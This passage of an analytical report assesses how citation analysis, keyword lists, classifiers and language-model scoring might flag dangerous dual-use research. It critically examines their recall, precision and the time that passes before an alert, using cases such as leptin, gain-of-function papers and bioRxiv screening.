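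A breakthrough does not always create a new cluster. When researchers found a practical way to make graphene in 2004, groups already working on graphite adopted it, and others moved over from carbon nanotubes and related subjects. New clusters formed later, around applications such as batteries. A monitor that flagged only new clusters would have missed the 2004 paper that led to this work.

### Papers that are about to spread

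DELPHI, which James Weis and Joseph Jacobson of MIT presented in 2021, scores individual papers. It is trained on a network of papers, authors and institutions, built from articles published in 42 biotechnology-related journals between 1980 and 2019. It predicts a paper's position in that network five years after publication, adjusted for the paper's age, and counts the top 5% as high-impact.

In a blinded test on past data, DELPHI identified 19 of 20 seminal biotechnologies from 1980 to 2014, though MIT News reports in *Using machine learning to predict high-impact research* that it identified all of them. Some of the signals came within a year of publication. According to MIT News, DELPHI also finds more than twice as many high-impact papers as a simple citation count, including 60% of the "hidden gems" that a citation threshold would miss.

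DELPHI's score of 19 out of 20 measures recall on a list of famous successes. A program that flagged every paper in the database would have scored 20. To judge DELPHI as an alarm, we would also need to know how many unimportant papers it flagged, which the list of 20 cannot show. Even perfect performance would produce a long list, because 5% of 100,000 papers is 5,000. Weis and Jacobson wanted to help funders and investors diversify what they fund, and a long list that includes some unimportant papers is fine for that purpose.

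A year is fast for citation analysis, but DELPHI scores papers that are already published, and the score depends on how other researchers have begun to use them.

### Breakthroughs before the prizes

*Prediction of transformative breakthroughs in biomedical research* (Davis, Busse and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from a group centred on the NIH office that analyses the agency's research portfolio, makes the most ambitious claim. It reports a pattern in co-citation networks that identifies a topic up to twelve years before its breakthrough. NIH says the tool now scans more than 35 million publications and that a patent is pending.

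In *Mirror mirror on the wall, what is the fairest funding call?*, Townson (2026) describes how the team used PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers, to build a separate co-citation network for each year from 1981 to 2017. Each network excluded papers published after its year. The team divided each network into clusters and matched the clusters from year to year to trace how each topic grew, split and merged. By the end there were about 50,000 topics.

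They then chose 21 breakthroughs that had won major prizes, such as a Nobel Prize or a Lasker Award, and examined the topic clusters that preceded them. These clusters had grown, held together well, and contained papers with more citations than usual for their age and field. They had also merged with other clusters more often than ordinary topics do. The best single indicator was the share of new papers.

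The share of a cluster's papers that are new works better than a count of new papers. Suppose a cluster has 200 papers this year, of which 80 were in it last year, 30 are older papers that moved in from other clusters, and 90 are new. The share of new papers is 45%. A mature field with 5,000 papers might gain 400 in the same year, over four times as many, but its share is only 8%. A high share means that much of the work people are reading and citing on the topic is at most a year or two old.

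The share alone would flag many tiny clusters, for the same reason that a doubling from four papers to eight means little. The team therefore combined several indicators in a logistic regression, a model that turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. Their code, listed as Ecosyste.ms' *predictivebreakthroughs*, then filters the candidates again for the breakthrough signal. This leaves four or five topics a year, or about one in 10,000.

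Townson reports that 135 of the comparison clusters appeared in better-cited journals, on average, than the breakthrough clusters did, so journal prestige would not have worked as a substitute.

### Seventeen out of eighteen, or sixteen

To test the model, Davis and colleagues looked for every signal between 1994 and 1997 and found 18. Kristine Willis, a senior member of the team, writes in *Making Our Own Luck* that 17 of them led to a breakthrough. These include the sequencing of the human genome, the directed evolution of enzymes, and super-resolution microscopy. Townson counts differently, reporting that two of the 18 topics have not received a major award and that one of those two is a known false positive.

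The two counts are compatible. Sixteen topics won a major award, one arguably deserved to, and one failed. The unrewarded success is probably the development of questionnaires that measure quality of life in people with HIV, since Willis calls this a breakthrough but could find no significant recognition for the people behind it. The definition used to choose the training cases requires a breakthrough to have won a prize, which gives a rate of 16 of 18, or 89%. Willis also counts the unrewarded topic, which gives 17 of 18, or 94%.

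Eighteen cases are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. The exact binomial 95% interval runs from 73% to 99.9% for 17 successes and from 65% to 99% for 16. If only 73% of such signals really led to breakthroughs, a test of 18 would still find 17 or more successes about once in 40 tries. Even a rate at the bottom of the range would be remarkable for a list this selective, but a funder who relied on the 94% figure might find that about one signal in three didn't lead to a breakthrough.

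The interval accounts only for chance, and there are other reasons for caution. Members of the team judged which topics had led to breakthroughs more than 20 years later, and in that time many busy areas of biomedicine produce something that deserves a prize. A helpful comparison would be how many of the 18 fastest-growing topics that did not trigger the signal in the same years also succeeded. The success rate also does not measure what share of all breakthroughs the method catches. Biomedicine may well have had others in the making between 1994 and 1997, and Willis accepts that the method may not capture every one.

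Willis has proposed a better test, which would take all the signals from 2018 to 2023, about 30 topics, and randomly choose half for a decade of generous funding. Comparing the two halves after five and ten years is meant to show whether the money helps. For forecasting, the unfunded half would be more informative, because it would show how often a signal proves correct when nobody acts on it.

### Leptin

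Willis's most detailed example also best shows what the signal can and cannot do. Around 1950, scientists noticed a type of laboratory mouse that inherited severe obesity. Experiments suggested that these mice lacked a substance in the blood that normally controls appetite, but for decades nobody could identify it.

| Event | Year | Relative to the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues identify and sequence the *ob* gene | 1994 | 2 years before |
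| Three papers show that the gene's protein, leptin, is a hormone that regulates body weight | 1995 | 1 year before |
| The co-citation network shows the breakthrough signal | 1996 | – |
| Friedman and Douglas Coleman receive a Lasker Award | 2010 | 14 years after |

The signal would have been very useful to a funder, since a programme officer who saw it in 1996 could have backed leptin research 14 years before the prize committee honoured it. It is much less useful for early warning, because by 1996 the gene sequence had been public for two years and the hormone's function for one. If *ob* had been a gene that makes a virus more dangerous, an alert that year could not have prevented the publication of either finding and could only have influenced the follow-up work.

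This is hard to reconcile with the advertised lead times. Willis gives an average of five years before a discovery, and NIH gives two to twelve. These figures depend on which event counts as the breakthrough. A field usually has several candidates: the first result that makes the rest possible, the demonstration that convinces everyone, and the first use in patients. A signal can come years before the first use in patients but still come after the first result. For warning purposes, the first result is the one that matters, because it is the enabling paper.

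The delay is hard to avoid. Willis suggests that the model detects the rush of scientists who change direction and start publishing on a foundational advance. If that is right, the signal cannot come before the enabling paper, because it is a reaction to it. Co-citation adds to the delay because it depends on later papers. The team plans to add preprints, according to preLights' *Can we spot scientific breakthroughs before they happen?* (2026). That would save some months of journal delay, but scientists would still have to read the first paper and respond to it.

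### Drugs, years before approval

Arabi and Hutchins, who also co-wrote the breakthrough preprint, applied similar methods to a more practical outcome in *Forecasting novel therapeutic development in biomedical research* (2026). They tried to predict which research topics would lead to a new drug. They counted a topic as a success if it came to include a paper on a pivotal trial, which is a trial that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relied on when it approved the drug.

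They clustered papers by direct citation after removing redundant links. If a paper cited both A and B, and B also cited A, they dropped the paper's own link to A. This raised the model's F1 score from 0.78 to 0.84. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high.

The most useful features were again signs that many researchers were moving into a topic. Successful topics had many recent papers and more clinical studies. They also had a smaller share of original research than usual, because so many people were writing reviews and news articles about them. Specialists already know about a topic by that stage.

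Arabi and Hutchins then traced back the topics behind 99 approved drugs. The model flagged about 80% of them before approval and 65% at least eight years before. For 29 of the drugs, they could also find the start date of a pivotal phase 2 trial, an early test of whether a drug works in patients. The model flagged the topic before the trial began in 86% of those cases. It also flagged eight of ten best-selling drugs that were not used in its training.

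Those are long lead times, but drug approval is slow and begins well after the basic science. By one estimate, 17 years pass between the research that supports a new treatment and its use in ordinary care. A signal ten years before approval can therefore come years after the enabling paper, as it did with leptin.

The F1 score also comes from an artificial sample in which half the topics were successes. In the real literature, successes are a tiny fraction of tens of thousands of topics, so the same model would raise far more false alarms for every correct one. Some apparent false alarms might be correct, since the list of approved drugs used for the training data was incomplete.

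Arabi and Hutchins also checked 21 drugs that had seemed promising in phase 2 and then failed in larger trials. The model had flagged the topics behind 13 of them (62%), on average seven years before the failure, compared with 82% for the approved drugs. The paper reports no significant difference, with a p-value of 0.55, but Fisher's exact test on those counts gives about 0.08. The model may therefore separate successful drugs from failed ones slightly, although it flagged the topics behind most of both.

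Arabi and Hutchins conclude that the model identifies promising lines of research rather than individual drugs. For instance, the cancer drug iniparib failed, while olaparib and niraparib, from the same class, succeeded. They also found that the disease, but not the name of the drug, was usually near the top of each topic's list of subject terms. A monitor for dangerous research would probably have the same limitation. It might identify the right family of viruses but not the technique that makes one of them more dangerous.

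Unlike the other results, some of their forecasts are about outcomes that nobody can know yet, so those outcomes can't have influenced the forecasts. Using data up to 2025, they published a list of 43 topics that they expect to yield new treatments, including one on dysbiosis, an unhealthy imbalance of microbes in the body.

### The paper that comes first

Maillart and colleagues extended earlier work on concept networks by Gu and Krenn, who explain in *Forecasting high-impact research topics* (2024) why it is difficult to predict the enabling paper itself. A program can predict a paper's impact only once the research is complete, and by then the idea behind it is old. Gu and Krenn therefore turned to concepts, which exist before anyone combines them.

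*PreScience* (2026) is a benchmark that tests how well AI models can forecast four steps of a scientific advance: who will work together, which earlier papers they will build on, what the title and abstract of their paper will be, and how many citations it will soon attract. According to Ai2, the institute that released it, the data include about 100,000 AI papers from October 2023 to October 2025. The third step is as close as anyone has come to the forecast an early warning system would need. But an accurate abstract of an unwritten dangerous paper would itself be an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information.

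Even then, someone would have to recognise the abstract as dangerous, and none of these systems has learned to do that. Their developers trained them on growth, influence, prizes and drug approvals, which are all forms of scientific success. The one apparent false positive among the 18 breakthrough signals was the development of the painkillers Vioxx and Celebrex, which met every criterion for a breakthrough. Five years after the FDA approved Vioxx, researchers linked it to serious heart problems, and the manufacturer withdrew it. The signal did not indicate this risk, and the results recorded the harm only as a failed prediction of success. If a system failed to flag a dangerous technique that two or three laboratories published and everyone else ignored, that would not count as an error.

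## How can dangerous research be told from research that is merely growing?

Growth in the number of papers on a topic does not show what someone could do with the results. Some growing topics are dangerous and some are harmless, and the same is true of topics that are not growing.

| | Little reason for concern | Serious reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| **Growing fast** | Research on HIV in Nigeria | Quantum computing |
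| **Not growing fast** | The classification of mosses | One-off experiments, such as the mousepox study |

*Scientometric trends for coronaviruses and other emerging viral infections* summarises a study in which publications about HIV in Nigeria rose from 1 to 33. That growth is probably good news. *The TIM Dual-use dashboard* (Sevini, Caponetti and colleagues, 2025) shows that publications on quantum computers have also grown, almost exponentially. A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use.

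One-off experiments are the hardest case for a monitor. The United States spent billions of dollars more on biodefence research after 2001, yet according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, people discussing the risks kept citing the same few experiments. A single paper has no growth rate, so a monitor that first selects fast-growing topics and then checks them for danger would discard it at the first step. Judging danger first avoids this but requires judging every paper.

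Jonathan Tucker, an American specialist in chemical and biological weapons, separated growth from danger in a framework for assessing new technologies, published in a 2012 book. His team rated the risk of misuse by how accessible a technology is, how easy it is to misuse, how much harm misuse could do and how soon it could happen. They used the technology's rate of advance in a separate rating of how well governments and others could control it. In *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*, a review of the book published by the Arms Control Association, Michael Moodie calls the ratings unavoidably subjective and wonders whether another group with equal expertise would have reached the same ones.

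No instrument measures danger, so a program has to use a standard set by people. This can be a legal list, expert definitions, written instructions to a language model, or a researcher's idea of which findings would matter if someone combined them.

### Matching papers against a control list

The European Union keeps a list of dual-use goods and technologies that exporters need authorisation to send abroad. Publishing technical information or sharing it with a foreign partner can also require authorisation, so universities need to know which of their research the list might cover. In 2020 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, worked with the University of Liège to build TIM Dual-use, a public website that helps them find out.

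The site searches 102 million documents dating back to 1996. They come from Scopus, a large database of abstracts from peer-reviewed publications, from the European Patent Office's worldwide patent database, and from the EU's records of research projects it funds. Sevini and colleagues list 384 keyword searches. Most correspond to items in the control list's ten categories, which range from nuclear materials to aerospace. Others cover emerging technologies, such as artificial intelligence and biotechnology, that are mostly not yet on the list.

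Each search combines keywords with AND, OR and NOT. For example, a search for laser gyroscopes might look for "laser AND gyroscope" in a paper's title or abstract. Both words must appear in the same field, so the search misses a paper with "laser" only in its title and "gyroscope" only in its abstract, unless it was written to allow for that case. Every extra AND removes some irrelevant papers, but it also removes relevant ones that use other words, which happens often because the legal language of the control list differs from the language scientists use. For emerging technologies, the team deliberately kept the searches broad because nobody knows all the possible uses yet.

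The share of papers a keyword filter flags can depend more on how strict the filter is than on what the papers contain. *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (2025) describes a keyword filter for removing risky text from language models' training data. On the same collection of coronavirus papers, the filter removed 0.46% of the records at its first level, 20.87% at its second and 70.40% at its third. A flag rate therefore means little without the threshold used to produce it.

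The main problem with list matching is that a controlled item often differs from an ordinary one by a number, such as the tensile strength of a material or the precision of a testing machine. Authors rarely put that number in the title or abstract, so better keywords would not solve the problem. A search may not distinguish a paper on a fibre for bicycle frames from a paper on a fibre strong enough for missile parts. Sevini and colleagues conclude that a technical expert always has to assess the results. In the training slides *TIM Dual-use web-platform*, Sevini and Caponetti likewise describe the searches as a compromise and tell users that the papers found "merit further assessment".

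Sevini and colleagues give the update cycle as six months, while the Joint Research Centre's web page for the tool gives it as a year. Either is far too slow for a preprint server that decides within days, but fast enough for the tool's main purposes, which are to help institutions review what they have already published and to find departments that need training in export rules. A list also contains only the dangers that someone has already recognised and managed to get listed.

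### Teaching a classifier what experts look for

Another way is to have experts describe a type of research and train a program to find it. *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape*, a CSET study (Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues, 2023), did this for experiments that change a pathogen's ability to cause disease. It classified experiments that increase this ability as gain-of-function research, in the broad sense, and those that decrease it as loss-of-function research, such as weakening a virus to make a vaccine.

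The team started from PubMed, which holds about 37 million records, and kept 159,227 papers that had abstracts, were published from 2000 onwards, and carried subject tags for both animals and pathogens. That was still too many to read, so they wrote 201 rules of thumb. For example, the word "recombinant" in an abstract counted in favour of including a paper, and "human trial" counted against. None of these rules is reliable alone, but a program combined them into provisional labels, which the team used to train a neural network. The network picked out about 7,000 papers published up to mid-2022.

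CSET's experts then checked samples by hand. They estimated the classifier's recall at 0.80 from 200 papers and its precision at 0.58 from another 1,000. If the classifier picked out 7,000 papers, about 4,060 of them fit the definition, and it missed about 1,000 others that did. The corrected total is uncertain because Schuerger and colleagues also give 7,000 as their estimate of how many papers fit the definition. When the experts labelled the same 50 papers, they agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce).

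So people can define this kind of research consistently and software can find most of it. But the papers it finds are mostly not alarming. The experts examined 488 of them in detail and estimated that loss-of-function results are nearly twice as common as gain-of-function results, with 29% of papers reporting both. About a quarter of the papers concerned vaccines. In one gain-of-function study, researchers infected mice with a bacterium that does not normally infect them, in order to see how it interacts with a living host. The pathogens varied just as much:

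- 58% of the papers used pathogens for which US guidance recommends biosafety level 2, meant for moderate-risk agents.
- 25% used pathogens at level 3, for agents that may spread through the air and kill.
- Fewer than 1% used pathogens at level 4, the highest.

The two H5N1 studies that started much of the public debate infected ferrets, but only about 2% of the 7,000 papers did. A funder who treated all the papers as dangerous would review a lot of ordinary medicine. But screening only for advanced gene editing would miss some dangerous research, because about a fifth of the papers used an older technique that does not need it.

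Researchers often cannot predict whether a change will make a pathogen stronger or weaker, as Schuerger and colleagues also found, so the classifier would probably work less well on grant applications than on abstracts.

### Asking a language model to score the danger

Sharma and colleagues screened 52,713 bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025 and tried to have a program rate danger directly. They searched for terms drawn from the 2024 US policy on dual-use research and the 2025 control list of the Australia Group, an association of countries that coordinates export controls against chemical and biological weapons. A listed term appeared in 2,361 preprints (4.5%), and they scored the 1,000 most recent of these.

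Sharma and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score each preprint's title and abstract from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine covered types of dual-use research of concern (DURC), such as making a treatment less effective, and three covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Sharma and colleagues devised the other five to measure how much practical detail an abstract reveals. A score of 3 meant clear indirect or partial direct evidence, and a 5 meant explicit evidence. The model scored each preprint three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. They flagged a preprint if its average score on any criterion was at least 3.

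This rule flagged 232 of the 1,000 preprints, or 23.2%. Of these, 114 reached the threshold on a DURC criterion, 142 on a pandemic criterion and 53 on a criterion for practical detail, and 13 did so on all three kinds. The overall rate is high partly because a preprint can be flagged on any of 17 criteria. The most common DURC flag, for a change in which species a pathogen can infect, applied to only 3.5% of the preprints. If the overall rate held for all 2,361 preprints, someone would have to read about 550 flagged preprints.

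The model's instructions include a worked example, a study comparing how well existing strains of H5N1 spread among hamsters. It scores 3 for "enhancement" on the grounds that differences between strains imply that the virus could adapt, although the study did not enhance any strain. Health agencies need comparisons like this to know which strains to watch. Sharma and colleagues also mention a flagged study of a bat coronavirus, whose purpose they describe as a legitimate public health goal.

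To check the scoring, they ran two control groups and a second model, gpt-oss-120b, whose weights are public.

| Preprints | Average score across the 17 criteria |
|---|---|
| 500 random arXiv preprints | 0.001 |
| 500 bioRxiv preprints with no listed term | 0.020 |
| 1,000 bioRxiv preprints with a listed term, scored by gpt-oss-120b | 0.19 |
| The same 1,000, scored by GPT-4.1 | 1.162 |

The scores put the groups in the right order, but this was an easy test. Most arXiv preprints are not about biology, so a model can give them a zero with little ability to recognize danger. A more useful control would be a set of preprints that discuss listed pathogens but that experts had judged harmless.

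The two models' average scores for the same preprints also differ by a factor of six, so the number of flags may depend heavily on which model one uses. GPT-4.1's average of 1.162 is hard to reconcile with the paper's graphs, which show few scores as high as 1. The average may leave out scores of zero.

The second control group does not rule out large gaps in the word lists either. Even if the model had flagged none of those 500 preprints, the true rate among the 50,352 that the word lists excluded could be as high as 0.6%, or about 300 preprints. That is more than half the 550 flags expected from the preprints the lists kept.

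Sharma and colleagues measured agreement between the three runs with Krippendorff's alpha. For GPT-4.1, it ranged from 0.33 to just under 0.80, the usual minimum for reliable conclusions, depending on the criterion. Eight of the 17 criteria reached 0.67, the minimum for exploratory work, one of them only after rounding. Agreement was lowest on the criteria for practical detail. For gpt-oss-120b, the paper's summary lists ten criteria as reaching 0.67, but only five of the individual values are that high.

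The paper also labels some criteria inconsistently across its tables and figures. In the definitions, D5 is aerosol transmission and D9 is novel or synthetic biology, but in the table of agreement scores, D5 is enhanced virulence and D9 is weaponization. A reader therefore cannot be sure which kind of danger the model scored consistently.

A more basic problem is that agreement between runs only measures repeatability. A model that gave the same wrong scores in all three runs would still get a perfect alpha. Sharma and colleagues did no large-scale comparison with human experts, and they describe the scores as algorithmic consensus, not definitive judgements of risk. Precision is therefore unknown, and either 20 or 200 of the 232 preprints could be concerning. CSET's older classifier has a narrower task, but its error rate is roughly known.

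The language model's main advantage is speed. It needs only a title and an abstract, so a server could run it on every new submission before posting it. Sharma and colleagues suggest that institutions' safety committees could use such a tool to decide which submissions experts should review first.

### Combining papers that do not cite each other

List matching, classifiers and language models all assess papers one at a time. But a danger may be visible only to someone who reads two harmless papers together, and their authors may never have heard of each other. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* explains that Don Swanson, an American information scientist, called such knowledge "undiscovered public knowledge".

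In Swanson's first example, some papers reported that people with Raynaud's phenomenon, a circulation disorder, often have unusually thick blood. Nutrition papers reported that fish oil makes blood less thick. No paper connected the disorder with fish oil, but Swanson proposed that fish oil might treat it. Medical experiments supported the idea two years later, according to *Supervised Learning Based Hypothesis Generation from Biomedical Literature*. More generally, when one literature links A to B and another links B to C, a program that finds B in both can suggest a link between A and C.

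Swanson, Smalheiser and Bookstein (2001), in *Information discovery from complementary literatures*, used related logic to look for viruses that someone might develop into weapons. They collected two sets of papers on different aspects of viruses relevant to that question and found that very few papers belonged to both. A program then listed every virus that appeared in both sets. The list included most of the viruses that military experts had independently listed as the greatest threats, far more than chance would explain. Swanson and colleagues inferred that the other viruses on their list shared important characteristics with the known threats, and they intended the list to guide research on defences.

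The comparison with the military list, like DELPHI's score on famous biotechnologies, measures only recall. Some of the success could also be due to fame, because a heavily studied virus is likely to appear in almost any two sets of virus papers.

Later researchers automated more of the process. Hu, Yoo and colleagues, in *Mining Candidate Viruses as Potential Bio-terrorism Weapons from Biomedical Literature*, ran several searches and treated a virus as suspicious if it appeared in more than one set of results. *Text Mining the Biomedical Literature for Identification of Potential Virus/Bacterium* (2008) describes a program that learns from agents already recognised as weapons and suggests others. Training on known agents probably helps a program find similar ones but makes it worse at finding new kinds of threat.

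A warning would also be most useful for a new kind of threat. Kostoff points out in *Predicting Biowarfare Agents Takes on Priority* that nobody would have a vaccine or a detection method ready for an agent that nobody had recognised as a weapon. Citation clustering is poorly suited to finding a threat that comes from connecting two separate literatures. Literatures that ignore each other share few references, so a program that groups papers by citations will put them in different clusters and show the connection only after someone has made it. Swanson's method looks for the connection in the papers' words instead. Its output is itself an information hazard, because it lists dangerous possibilities that nobody had written down before.

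### What a paper leaves out

All of these methods work from written text, which is an incomplete guide to what people can do. Vogel (2019), in *Big Data and Biodefense*, makes this objection using the 2002 synthesis of poliovirus. Vogel studied how the laboratory did the work and found that critical parts depended on craft skills that are hard to pass on to another laboratory. Many people had feared that terrorists could follow the published method, since the steps were public and the materials were for sale, but someone with the same protocol, equipment and DNA would have failed without those skills.

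Social scientists distinguish *explicit knowledge*, which can be written down, from *tacit knowledge*, which people learn only by doing the work, often beside someone more experienced. A program that reads papers can capture only explicit knowledge. It also can't determine whether anyone has the materials or intends to cause harm. Tucker's team left intent out of its ratings and assumed that some people would have it, to avoid speculating about motives without evidence. Skills and resources can completely change how dangerous a technology is. In a second review of Tucker's book, *Innovation, Dual use, and Security* (2013), Robert Sprinkle writes that a terrorist group would find the technologies it covers far beyond its abilities without help from a state or a company, while an advanced state might succeed over time.

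How much protection tacit knowledge gives is disputed, and Vogel does not claim that every experiment is as hard to copy as this one. Language models are also lowering part of the barrier. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that they let people with little training match experts on biology tasks done at a computer. These tasks do not test whether someone can keep a cell culture alive, so the result weakens the objection more for planning and analysis than for lab work.

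Defenders of monitoring can reply that a monitor only has to pick out papers for a person to read, not measure capability. That person can then ask about skills, materials and likely users. Vogel's chapter supports this role, since it quotes two other researchers who see data analysis as a way to narrow what experts examine. It also shows what happens without the expert. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from web searches, matched flu to unrelated searches such as "high school basketball", which a person checking the list would have removed at once. In part of the 2012–2013 season, it predicted twice as many doctors' visits as US health authorities recorded.

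Sending flagged papers to reviewers works only if the reviewers look beyond the text. A monitor adds very little if it sends them an abstract and they read nothing else. Vogel's 2014 policy brief for International Security, *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science*, describes how the US government's biosecurity advisory board reviewed the H5N1 papers. Its members spoke with the two lead scientists, but they did not visit the laboratories or interview in depth the people who had done the experiments. They therefore could not tell how hard the work would be to repeat, which was what they most needed to know.

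The reply also addresses only false alarms. A paper that leaves out the skills an experiment requires makes the research look easier to misuse than it is, and a reviewer can correct that error. But when an abstract leaves out the detail that makes the research dangerous, such as the strength of a material or an unexpected side result, the paper looks ordinary, so the monitor does not flag it and no reviewer sees it.

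## How much time is lost before an alert?

Monitors judge research by its abstract, which most of them receive long after the experiment. Six intervals separate the laboratory work from a human decision: experiment to preprint, preprint to journal article, publication to database entry, publication to first citations, first citations to a detectable cluster, and alert to decision. Researchers have measured the middle four, though often in only one field or on papers that are now old. The intervals can overlap, because other scientists can cite a preprint while a journal is still reviewing it.

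### From the laboratory to the database

There seems to be no general figure for the time from experiment to preprint, because laboratories rarely publish the date on which they got a result and authors post at different points. Abdill and Blekhman (2019), in *Tracking the popularity and outcomes of all bioRxiv preprints*, found 122 preprints that a journal published within a week of posting, so those authors must have waited until peer review was nearly over. Screening usually adds only a day or two at bioRxiv, but VeriXiv, which runs more extensive checks, averages 15 days from submission to posting, according to Gates Open Research's *VeriXiv's role in shaping preprint publishing*.

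Journal publication takes much longer. In Abdill and Blekhman's data, which run to November 2018, the median time from posting a preprint to publishing it in a journal was 166 days, or about five and a half months. One preprint in ten took more than 346 days. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a review, reports a similar lag in physics, more than a year in mathematics, and only two months for preprints on COVID-19 interventions.

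Such medians are probably too low because they leave out preprints that are still waiting to be published. *Phase 1 of the National Institutes of Health Preprint Pilot* reports an average wait of 100 days after the pilot's first year and 162 days a year later. Journals may have slowed down, but the extra year also allowed slower papers to be published and counted.

The time from submission to publication varies more than sixfold among journals. *Hold On Hope*, a 2026 analysis of PubMed records for cell biology journals, reports a 2025 median of 57 days for *Cells* and 381.5 days for *Nature Cell Biology*. Most of that time passes before the journal accepts the paper. A monitor that covers only journals may therefore be slowest to detect research published in some of the most prestigious ones.

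A monitor that tracks only journal articles would miss some research entirely. Badalova, Sienkiewicz and Mayr (2026), in *PreprintToPaper dataset*, tried to match 145,517 bioRxiv preprints with journal articles. About 62% had an official link to an article, 13% had a likely match but no link, and 25% had neither. When a link is missing, a database may also treat the preprint and the article as two papers and divide their citations between them. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) warns that OpenAlex may undercount citations to some famous AI papers for this reason. A monitor that issues an alert at a certain number of citations would then issue it later.

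After publication, an article still has to enter a database. Haustein, Bowman and Costas (2015), in *When is an article actually published?*, measured this delay for 2012 papers in Web of Science, a large subscription database. It averaged 39 days after online publication for the publisher PLOS, 83 for Nature Publishing Group, 97 for Wiley-Blackwell and 163 for Springer.

Free search engines can be much faster. In a small sample described in *Google Scholar as a data source for research assessment* (2018), Google Scholar indexed one journal's articles within one to three days. *A new methodology for comparing Google Scholar and Scopus* (2015) found that Scopus typically took about two months longer than Google Scholar, largely because it added the reference lists of forthcoming articles late. Bibliographic coupling can in principle work on the day of publication, but only if the reference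 list is available by then.

The problem persists for preprints. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which assembled a collection of AI papers, reports that every index it used lagged on recent preprints and that some papers had no usable reference list. The collection drew on citations and the indexes' subject labels, so it could miss a new preprint that had neither.

### Waiting for other researchers

A paper's first citation takes time because someone has to find the paper, do their own work and publish it. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (Frachtenberg, 2023) followed 2,088 conference papers from 2017 using Google Scholar. The average wait for a first citation was about nine months. The share of papers with no citations was 57% after six months, 24% after a year and 11% after eighteen months.

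Many of the earliest citations also came from the papers' own authors. Among papers cited in the first six months, self-citations made up an average of 56% of the total. A self-citation shows that the original team is continuing its work, which may be useful to a reviewer, but it isn't evidence that the idea has spread.

For comparisons between fields, the best figures here are older. Abramo, Cicero and D'Angelo (2011), in *Assessing the varying level of impact measurement accuracy*, tracked 37,430 Italian publications from 2001. Their results imply these shares of all papers with at least one citation:

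| Field | By the end of 2002 | By the end of 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57% | 74% |
| Biology | 51% | 67% |
| Biomedical research | 51% | 67% |
| Clinical medicine | 50% | 67% |
| Physics | 47% | 58% |
| Earth and space science | 31% | 48% |
| Engineering | 24% | 38% |
| Mathematics | 21% | 36% |

About half of the biology papers had no citations one to two years after they appeared. Preprints have probably shortened this wait since then. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons* reports that AI papers are often cited before formal publication, but computer vision papers that reached 25 citations still took about 800 days on average to do so.

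A monitor needs more than one citation to detect a cluster, and how many it needs depends on what is being predicted. *Predicting translational progress in biomedical research* (Hutchins, Davis and colleagues, 2019) used two years of citations to predict whether a clinical trial or guideline would ever cite a paper. Its program was right 84% of the time, but a program that always answered "no" would be right 82% of the time, since only about 18% of research articles ever receive such a citation. The F1 score was 0.56 with two years of data and 0.68 with all the data available. Predictions kept improving until about seven years after publication.

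Growth forecasts are also delayed until a topic has enough recent papers. ETO refreshes the data in its Map of Science roughly once a month, but it forecasts growth only for clusters with at least 20 articles from the past twelve months. If a topic has two papers in its first year and the number published doubles each year, it passes that threshold in its fifth year.

### Two timelines

This example adds more realistic delays to the invented virology preprint from the discussion of lead time, which was posted on 1 March 2029 (month 0). Suppose one monitor uses a journal database and sends an alert when a paper has five citations, while another scans the text of every preprint on the day it is posted.

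| Step | Citation monitor | Text monitor | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory gets its result | −9 | −9 | Assumption |
| The preprint goes online | 0 | 0 | Starting point |
| A journal publishes the article | 5.5 | – | Measured median for bioRxiv |
| The article gets its fifth citation | 22.5 | – | Estimate from computer systems papers; the threshold is an assumption |
| The citing papers enter the database | 25.5 | – | Rounded from the measured delays for Web of Science |
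| **The monitor sends an alert** | **26.5** | **0** | Assumption: monthly and daily runs |
| A committee decides | 30.5 | 4 | Assumption: four months |

The 17 months from publication to the fifth citation come from Frachtenberg's figures. The first citation took 6.2 months on average, the second another 2.9, and the gaps then shrank slowly to 1.9 months for the tenth. These averages cover only papers that had at least ten citations after five years, so an obscure paper would take longer. Citations are also assumed to start with the journal article, which overstates the delay for a preprint that people read at once.

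These dates give the following lead times, in months:

| Intervention | Last useful month | Lead time, citation monitor | Lead time, text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse or redesign the original grant | −26 | −52.5 | −26 |
| Stop the experiment before it yields a result | −9 | −35.5 | −9 |
| Keep the preprint offline | 0 | −26.5 | 0 |
| Attach conditions to another group's follow-up grant | 9 | −17.5 | 9 |
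| Update the screening of DNA orders | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The original example had an alert three months after posting, which now looks very optimistic for a monitor that counts citations. Such a monitor would send its alert in May 2031, long after the other group had received its money. A delay of about two years also matches the leptin case, where the signal came two years after the gene sequence.

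If the citation monitor covered preprints, indexed them at once and counted citations from the day of posting, it would send its alert eight and a half months sooner, in month 18, which is still nine months too late for the follow-up grant. Lowering the threshold to a single citation would move the alert to about month 7. But only 1.5% of the papers Frachtenberg studied remained uncited after five years, so a monitor with that threshold would eventually flag nearly every paper.

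With the text monitor, the committee's review causes the entire delay after posting. The alert would come five months before the follow-up grant, provided the program had recognised the danger from the abstract. If the committee took two weeks instead of four months, the text monitor's alert would come much sooner, but the citation monitor's would still be more than two years late. Only the text monitor could keep the preprint offline, and only if the server ran it during screening and could hold a submission until someone had looked at it.

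### Sleeping beauties

Averages also hide *sleeping beauties*, papers that other researchers largely ignore for years, sometimes decades, before their citations surge. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) looked for them among 22 million papers from more than a century.

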